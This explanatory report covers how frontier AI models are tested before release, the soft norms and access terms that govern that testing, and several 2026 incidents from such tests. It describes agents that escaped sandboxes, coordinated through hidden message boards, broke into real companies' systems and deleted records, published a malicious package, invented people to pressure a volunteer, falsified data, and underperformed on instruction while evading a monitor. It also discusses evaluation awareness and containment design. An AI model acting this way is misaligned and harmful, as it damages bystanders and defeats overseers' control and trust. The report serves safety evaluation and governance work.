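# Informal norms and funder conditions in the pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

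## What makes testing a frontier model risky, and what can restrain it without law?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its own staff and sometimes a few outside organisations test it to find out what it can do, what harm it could cause or help someone cause, and whether the company's protections work. Few laws govern how they run these tests. The main restraints are research custom, grant conditions, ethics and peer review, companies' terms for outside access, and the companies' own promises. How well these restraints work became a practical concern in 2026, when models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic reached real-world systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

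A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the one behind the newest version of ChatGPT. Definitions vary slightly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) requires two properties: abilities close to or above the average of the best existing models, and some difference from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. It includes the second because researchers understand a new kind of model less well. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) uses the wording of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which requires only that a model match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes quickly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) listed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in May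 2026, and by July testers were working with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.

*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before its release to the public or to customers, much as a carmaker crash-tests a new car before selling it. Developers test their own models extensively. Third-party evaluators, which are outside companies, non-profits or government institutes, run further tests.

*Deployment-like conditions* are test conditions that resemble real use, such as live internet access, real tools, real users or long runs in which the model works by itself. *Safeguards-off testing* means testing a model without the filters that ship with its public version, to measure the most it can do. The usual barrier around such tests is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government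 body that tests frontier models, explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it runs models' tool use inside sandboxes for this reason. It adds that safe evaluation gets harder as models get more capable.

### Why a realistic test is also a dangerous one

Testing a model in a bare chat window shows only part of what it can do with tools, memory and time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of computer-attack skills, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, and OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound. Filters also lead tests to understate a model's abilities, because a refusal can look like an inability in the final score.

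Another problem with artificial conditions is that models can recognise them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes frontier models that can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and some that reason about how to respond. According to OpenAI's summary, the third-party evaluator Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. The model's good behaviour is reassuring, but less so if it behaved well because it recognised the test.

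So testers have sound reasons to add tools, time and network access and to remove filters, but these changes also extend what the model can reach. Lu explains that this matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a conventional program that fails a test case will keep failing it until a programmer changes the program. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can plan again, try another tool, hand work to a second agent or write new code, all within one run. Testers typically specify the outcome and leave the method open, so if the intended route is blocked, another company's service or the open internet may become useful to the agent.

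AISI's *Incident Report* describes the same dilemma from a tester's side. The institute allowed open internet access and disabled some filters to measure maximum capability, a choice it calls common practice in the field. In July 2026, agents in one such test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Lu thinks there is at least a partial solution. Testers can relax controls inside the sandbox while keeping an independent outer boundary closed. They can also place an imitation of an external system between the two, so that an agent that leaves the sandbox arrives somewhere harmless and the testers can watch what it does there. The outer controls can be simple, since a network block works without any understanding of the agent's plan. This reasoning seems right, but Lu reports no trial of the design. If the model recognises the imitation, the problem of evaluation awareness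 returns, and Lu concedes that a stop button cannot necessarily undo an effect on someone else's system.

People who discuss "safe testing" often conflate two questions: whether testers have examined a model enough to know what it can do, and whether the testing itself could hurt somebody. A short test in a sealed sandbox, with every filter on, may endanger no one but reveal very little. AISI's permissive test was good at drawing out the model's capabilities but bad at protecting bystanders.

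Most of the technical literature has focused on thoroughness. OpenAI's playbook, which appeared two months before the July incidents, says an evaluation report should contain the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods for drawing out ability and the checks on validity, but it does not list containment. Shevlane and colleagues do include containment, as one of eleven desirable qualities for such tests. Thoroughness also remains an unsolved problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. A rule that only demands more testing may therefore improve knowledge of the model while exposing more outsiders to it.

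### Four ways a test can do harm

A model under test can act on systems that have no part in the test. Lu points out that the damage may fall on organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model, as it did when Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three years earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself and spread might, in the extreme case, end with the model spreading.

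Tests can also deceive people who never agreed to take part, or expose them to harm. In an early example, from the testing of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Google DeepMind was also developing a game in which a model must lead an unaware human partner to say a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues, who report both cases, had modest harms in mind, such as emotional distress to online workers. They asked evaluators to establish safety protocols "where necessary" but did not say who decides when they are necessary.

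A sandbox offers no protection against harm through knowledge, since a perfectly contained test can still produce something dangerous to publish. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish several forms of it:

- Results can show that a new kind of weapon or attack is feasible, which may be enough to start a programme elsewhere. They recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.
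- Test questions can serve as training material for someone who wants a model with the dangerous skill.
- Methods for drawing out a hidden ability may work on similar models in the wrong hands.
- A model that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous, in order to study it, is itself a hazard. They compare the more inventive work of this sort to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

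The 2025 Singapore Consensus likewise suggests that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. Withholding them can conflict with good scientific practice. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to describe these methods, subject to security and confidentiality, because readers cannot judge a score without them.

The remaining danger is that somebody steals or misuses the unreleased model. Hurel and colleagues connect this danger to how much access a developer gives outsiders, using three levels from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026). With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and may allow some further training. White-box access opens everything, including the weights. These are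 the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers could run it. Each step allows a more rigorous test but carries a greater security risk.

The clearest case of a leak is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. A milder case followed in April 2026, when a small group reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

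This does not prove that evaluators are a major source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Better equipment would also ease the conflict between scrutiny and security. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. They think secure systems for outside audits can be built, but find that practice lags behind.

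### Danger before release

A model can be stolen even when no test is under way, which points to a wider problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, made the general case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, starting from a comparison with crash tests. A car, a toy or a medical device mainly endangers the person who uses it, so a check before sale comes early enough, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

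METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Outsiders may steal it. Employees may secretly misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers, which could happen even during training. A test just before release comes too late for all three. METR also noted that a company can end misuse by withdrawing the model from the public or stopping its own staff from using it, but the risk of theft continues as long as the company keeps the weights.

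METR called pre-deployment testing probably necessary but insufficient alone. It also wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test the model before wide internal use, secure its weights, monitor its internal use and tell the public more. It observed that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone puts their work to use.

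METR's argument holds up well, but it was about having and using a model, and METR did not list the test itself among the dangers. That omission matters because METR's remedy is to test earlier, when a company knows less about its model. Lu warns that a fresh round of training may have produced abilities that existing controls cannot handle, and earlier testing without better containment brings that hazard forward too. But Shevlane and colleagues describe release as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world, which is a fair reason to accept some risk in a test that might prevent a worse risk later.

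### What gives a soft norm its force

If a test can harm strangers and laws seldom specify how to run it, testers need another reason to be careful. One possible reason is a *soft norm*, a rule that others expect people to follow although no law enforces it. Anthropic tried to start one when it published its incidents and encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests in the same way. Legal scholars use the term "soft law", usually for written instruments. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and best practices. *Soft law 2.0* contrasts soft law with the "hard law" of legislation and regulation.

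Governments cannot directly enforce soft law, so its effect depends on whether people have an incentive to comply. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) calls this reliance on incentives soft law's most cited weakness. Marchant answers that others, such as insurers, can enforce it indirectly. In frontier model testing, four things can supply the incentive.

Public and private grant-makers can influence how the researchers and non-profits they fund run tests. They can set a *funder condition*, a requirement for receiving or keeping a grant, such as having a containment plan before any test begins. These conditions don't restrain a developer that pays for its own tests, because it has no grant to lose.

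Developers control access to their unreleased models, which gives them leverage over any outsider who wants to examine one. Their *access terms*, the conditions they set for these testers, can require care with the model and can also limit what the testers find out. Hurel and colleagues report that these terms vary greatly between companies and that there is no agreed minimum.

Journal editors and conference committees can influence researchers who need papers for their careers, because they decide what gets published. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* cites stem cell research, where scientists must show that they follow agreed standards to publish in any top journal. An AI company doesn't need journals, because it reports its tests in a *system card*, a document it writes and publishes itself.

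Evaluators and developers both have reputations to protect, which journalists, customers and independent researchers can damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities item by item, and gave one policy 0% for finding unknown risks because it described no procedure for doing so before deployment. Of the four, reputation bears most directly on the companies that own the models, but it works only on what outsiders hear about.

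## How are frontier models tested before release today?

Outsiders learn about a new model's tests mainly from its system card. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it released the model. The card covers dozens of tests, on subjects from virology to how the model responds to teenagers. OpenAI's own staff ran most of them, and a handful of outside organisations ran the rest with the access OpenAI gave them.

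### Who does the testing

The developer's own teams have the earliest and longest access to the model. They can test versions saved partway through training and rerun tests that give odd results, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore advises some separation between the staff who build a model and the staff who assess it.

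Some outside evaluators are private companies. Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested how often instructions hidden in other people's content could hijack Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Apollo Research come from non-profit AI safety research. METR is best known for measuring what models can do on their own over long tasks, while Apollo looks for deception and sabotage.

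Governments have their own testers, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both countries belong to an international network of ten members that shares testing methods.

AISI is part of the British state, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the leading companies have agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, and the institute picks models by estimated risk because it can't test every release. Burges Salmon, a law firm, likewise describes the work that Anthropic and OpenAI did with AISI and CAISI in 2025 as voluntary. The companies shared models, documents, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but they can offer less next time, or offer it later, and AISI can't insist on more. This gives AISI a reason to keep developers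 happy, although its findings on Astra were critical.

### One cybersecurity test from start to finish

AISI tested whether Astra would attack uninvolved people while working on an authorised hacking exercise. Models had recently done this to real open-source software projects, so the institute based a new evaluation on those cases. It gave Astra difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident.

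The evaluator chooses the task, within the access and time that the developer allows. Some written guidance exists. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, published its first good-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators decide beforehand why they are running a test, what exactly it measures and how it relates to the real world. The document covers simpler tests than this one, but the network thinks that many of its practices carry over to agents. Practice also changes with experience. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker explains how the limits of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text, led AISI towards larger simulated networks.

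AISI took the cautious option and gave Astra no access to the internet or to any real system or software project. Whenever Astra used a tool, other language models wrote a plausible response. According to the announcement of AISI's sandboxing toolkit, a senior person responsible for the work and a technical lead decide case by case what a model can access. Nothing requires other evaluators to discuss access or reach the same decision.

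The evaluator also writes the instructions, and their wording greatly affected the results of this test. When AISI did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and its actions included deceiving the simulated developers of other people's software. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A tester who tried only the stricter wording would have judged the model to be much safer. The model would have been much more dangerous in a live test if the tester had forgotten to mention the internet. The network asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt and its effect, and AISI reported both versions.

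Evaluators can ask for a model without safeguards, but only the developer can supply one, so in practice the decision is joint. OpenAI switched safeguards off for a related test. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking exercises, and planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer in the equipment around each exercise. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test involved two planted services and no cyber safeguards, and does not establish how Astra would behave at every boundary in real use.

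The network's custom is to ask evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. A tester could meet this request by giving a good reason for turning the safeguards off, even if the test was not run in a sandbox.

Evaluators also choose how many runs to do, within the limits of money and time. AISI did 500 runs per version, which was enough to catch rare behaviour. If a model breaks the rules in 0.4% of runs, as Astra did under the stricter wording, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 100 runs is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%. A tester with a budget for only 100 runs would therefore probably have reported a clean result. The network recommends repeating trials and calculating statistically how many test items are enough, balanced against cost.

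If the runs use the real internet and each has a 0.4% chance of attacking an outsider, 500 runs have roughly an 87% chance of producing at least one attack. The number of runs is therefore also a safety decision, but the network discusses it only in terms of statistics and cost.

AISI first counted the runs in which Astra attacked something out of bounds, and also read the model's reasoning. In a group of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often broke them anyway. It frequently tried to ask for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, in some cases after recognising that they were automated. A count alone would not show any of this, which is why the network wants evaluators to keep full logs, read transcripts and check any automated grader against human judgement.

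Astra's reasoning also made the score harder to interpret. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly declared parts of their environment simulated and then acted out of bounds. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out.

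The developer takes the last step. OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model, and it published AISI's main findings and their limitations in the system card. These appear some way into the card, which opens with seven points about the safety of the launch. One is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but none mentions AISI's result. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the alignment section to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

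Norms for reporting test results are still forming. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and use a result. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance makes an exception for sensitive material such as test questions about weapons and ways around safeguards.

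### What different levels of access let an outsider learn

AISI could read Astra's reasoning only because OpenAI allowed it. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give evaluators and developers common terms for such arrangements. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, what information they receive with that access and how much time they have.

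| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, visible reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each word and the filters' responses | Detailed account of the developer's test methods and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
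| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal workings and full access to its filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

With AL1, an outside evaluator can find fairly obvious dangers. Versions without safety training and the visible reasoning help them distinguish a model that can't do something from one that won't. But they have to try questions one at a time and can't cover every possible question.

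AL2 lets evaluators train the model further, which can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed. This gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. Evaluators can also use the probabilities to estimate how likely a rare response is without waiting for it to appear.

At AL3, the evaluator can look inside the model for signs that it is hiding an ability or holding back on a test, and can check the developer's claims against the original test records. The weights can stay on the developer's servers. The paper recommends this level for models with large jumps in ability, or when the release decision depends on the results. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 access on a closed commercial model.

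In practice, evaluators often get less than AL1, especially in time. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo had three days with Astra, and it had high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of them. Under the paper's standards, a model with a significant jump in capabilities should get AL2, and OpenAI describes Astra as a significant step up in cyber capabilities.

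AISI also could not finish testing whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving as an agent, and on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. The paper considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies because existing technical and legal protections can handle most of the added security risk. That seems plausible for model access, but giving testers more time is harder because each extra week can delay a release.

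The levels describe what the evaluator may see. They don't specify what the model may reach during the test, so an evaluator with AL3 access could still run an agent on the open internet.

### Why evaluators want more realism

Evaluators worry that test scores may understate what a model can do. Astra scored 63.33% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. That was below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold, but Astra had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in this field.

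Small computing budgets hold scores down too, and AISI reports that raising them even changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitoring system that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Astra result means that evaluators would struggle to notice if a model underperformed by its own choice. It isn't evidence that Astra does this, because Astra was following instructions.

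Evaluation awareness creates the opposite worry, that good behaviour is a performance. Apollo tested Astra in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra said in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting Astra's figure was 50.6%. The natural comparison would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, but Apollo had no access to that model's reasoning. (The higher figure for GPT-5.5 in the previous section comes from a single, different test.)

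Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The network also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

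Removing the clues is difficult. AISI asked an agent in a restricted environment to find out what it could about its surroundings. Although the agent could not reach the open internet, it identified the institute by name, worked out the full name of the person running it and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. An agent that can identify its tester can easily guess that it is being tested.

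Giving the model a real environment with real internet access can make a test harder to recognize. For Astra, OpenAI instead took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce the final step with simulated tools. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases. This is far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios, though the tasks and measurement methods differ too much for a strict comparison. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

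So tests can be quite realistic without live access to anyone else's systems, which weakens the claim that realistic tests must put outsiders at risk. However, the method covers only one step at a time and draws on OpenAI's own employees, who may not use the model as customers do.

### What written good practice covered by July 2026

Evaluators had written advice in the summer of 2026, but most of it was about how to get accurate results. The Frontier Model Forum's report of April 2025 describes three common approaches to testing. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it already considers safe. It can test the model for a specific skill that experts believe amateurs lack and would need for a serious attack. Or it can simulate much of an attack end to end, for instance by running a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the real steps with and without the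 model.

In its summary, the Frontier Model Forum calls the validity of the findings a key consideration for all of these approaches and describes what each needs to achieve it. It mentions safe conduct there only in part of one sentence, about balancing realistic conditions with "appropriate safety safeguards" in simulated attacks. The report does not cover third-party assessments.

AISI's sandboxing guidelines, released with its toolkit in August 2025, are the main exception, and they are almost entirely about safe conduct. They divide isolation into three questions: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. An evaluator can be strict on one and relaxed on another, for example by letting a model run any code inside a machine with no outside connection.

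At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes. AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the toolkit, and in June 2026 it published a broader *Engineering Playbook*. One of the playbook's five parts covers isolation and recommends matching containment to the risk of the work.

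Good guidance on how to build a sandbox still leaves a lot to testers' judgement, including when they may open it to the internet. AISI had the tools and had written the advice, but one of the tests that went wrong in July 2026 was its own, run with open internet access.

The international network's document appeared in the same month and is almost entirely about getting valid results. It recommends that evaluators use roughly 70 to 80% of their test questions to adjust the method and keep the rest for the final score. It gives no comparable figures for containment. It excludes agent tests and sandbox configuration from its scope, and refers readers to other publications for the sandbox configuration.

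The network recommends careful sandboxing and switching off unnecessary internet access because models cheat, for example by looking up answers online. The glossary adds that sandboxes reduce security risks. An evaluator who followed this advice just to prevent cheating would also protect bystanders, but might drop it whenever a test seemed to need the internet.

All of these documents were voluntary, and the one most concerned with safety left the hardest choices to testers. After the network presented its guidance at the Seoul meeting, AISI announced that network members would work on further good practice, particularly for agents.

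## What happened when tests in 2026 reached real people and systems?

In 2026, five organisations reported tests that had reached real people or systems: AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main cases all began as hacking exercises, so a model that attacked a stranger was doing roughly what the tester had asked, but to the wrong target. This makes it hard to say whether the model or the test went wrong, and the organisations involved have given different answers.

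### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, caught an autonomous AI system inside its servers. The system was made up of agents from a test at OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was behind it.

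OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the most that GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could do. The internal model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left off its public products' filters in order to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately.

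Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Instead, they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and looked for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has the best counts. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

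Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and also affected the owners of accounts on several other services. On 19 July agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

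The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the answer to their exercise, but they assumed the automated grader would also check how they had found it, so they tried to use Hugging Face's data to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were found.

According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It discovered that its agents were responsible on 19 July, after a security alert, and the next day it found that they had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. It told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face then published its own 23-page report (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders do not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

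OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run with the same kind of messaging, and the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. A week later the agents overloaded a shared service and it went down. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

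OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Some of the company's alarms worked, but it seems to have lacked a clear rule about which alarms must stop a test and who must hear about them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI clarified on 28 July that the research model was never meant for release. A rule that covered only models intended for release would not have applied to it, a gap METR had pointed to in January 2025.

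### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board, and analysed them using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR took no fee.

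OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded after the investigation that they were mainly trying to understand the grader. METR also looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group.

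METR had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, nearly all about what the models did and why. The scope did not include the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so METR did not examine whether staff should have stopped the run in June. METR also had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

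METR knew that its report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and it says this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about how OpenAI ran the test.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started searching on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and found three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs.

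All three incidents happened in test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Claude's task in each exercise was to find hidden text on the network of a made-up company. Anthropic had left off the filters against cyber misuse but kept the models' safety training. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew.

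In the first incident, the made-up company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

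The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its intended target and looked for others. It broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for a METR investigation, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September.

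The tests lacked two ordinary precautions. Nobody had checked beforehand that internet access was really blocked, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic was paying attention to security in general, and had moved roughly 150 engineers from product work to security, reliability and privacy that spring. But it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

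### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI compared an established simulated network with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all, with some safety filters off. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol did so in one of its 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

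In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run harmful code, and one person who was suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful. GitHub, where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

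The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and stopped the runs within about an hour. The team caught this through general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI published its report on 4 August.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without leaving its intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people, and says that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for earlier models with safety training.

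### Google and Meta

Google's incidents became public last, and only after a newspaper asked about them. In May, Irregular was testing Gemini with an exercise about a made-up company that shared its name with a real one, and the model got into the systems of three real companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that internet access was on by mistake and that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model took no information.

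Irregular says it notified the laboratories concerned in late July. Google contacted the three companies but did not confirm the incidents publicly until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google saw the break-ins as a case of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intend), and so did not think it had to disclose them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

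There was no working barrier here, and no rule about disclosure either, so Google could decide for itself which kinds of incident to make public. Anthropic had chosen differently seven weeks earlier, when it published its own incidents from Irregular's tests even though it also thought they were mainly operational failures.

Meta has said less about its incident. According to Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*, the company announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after an error by its testing partner. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, names Irregular as the firm involved in that test too.

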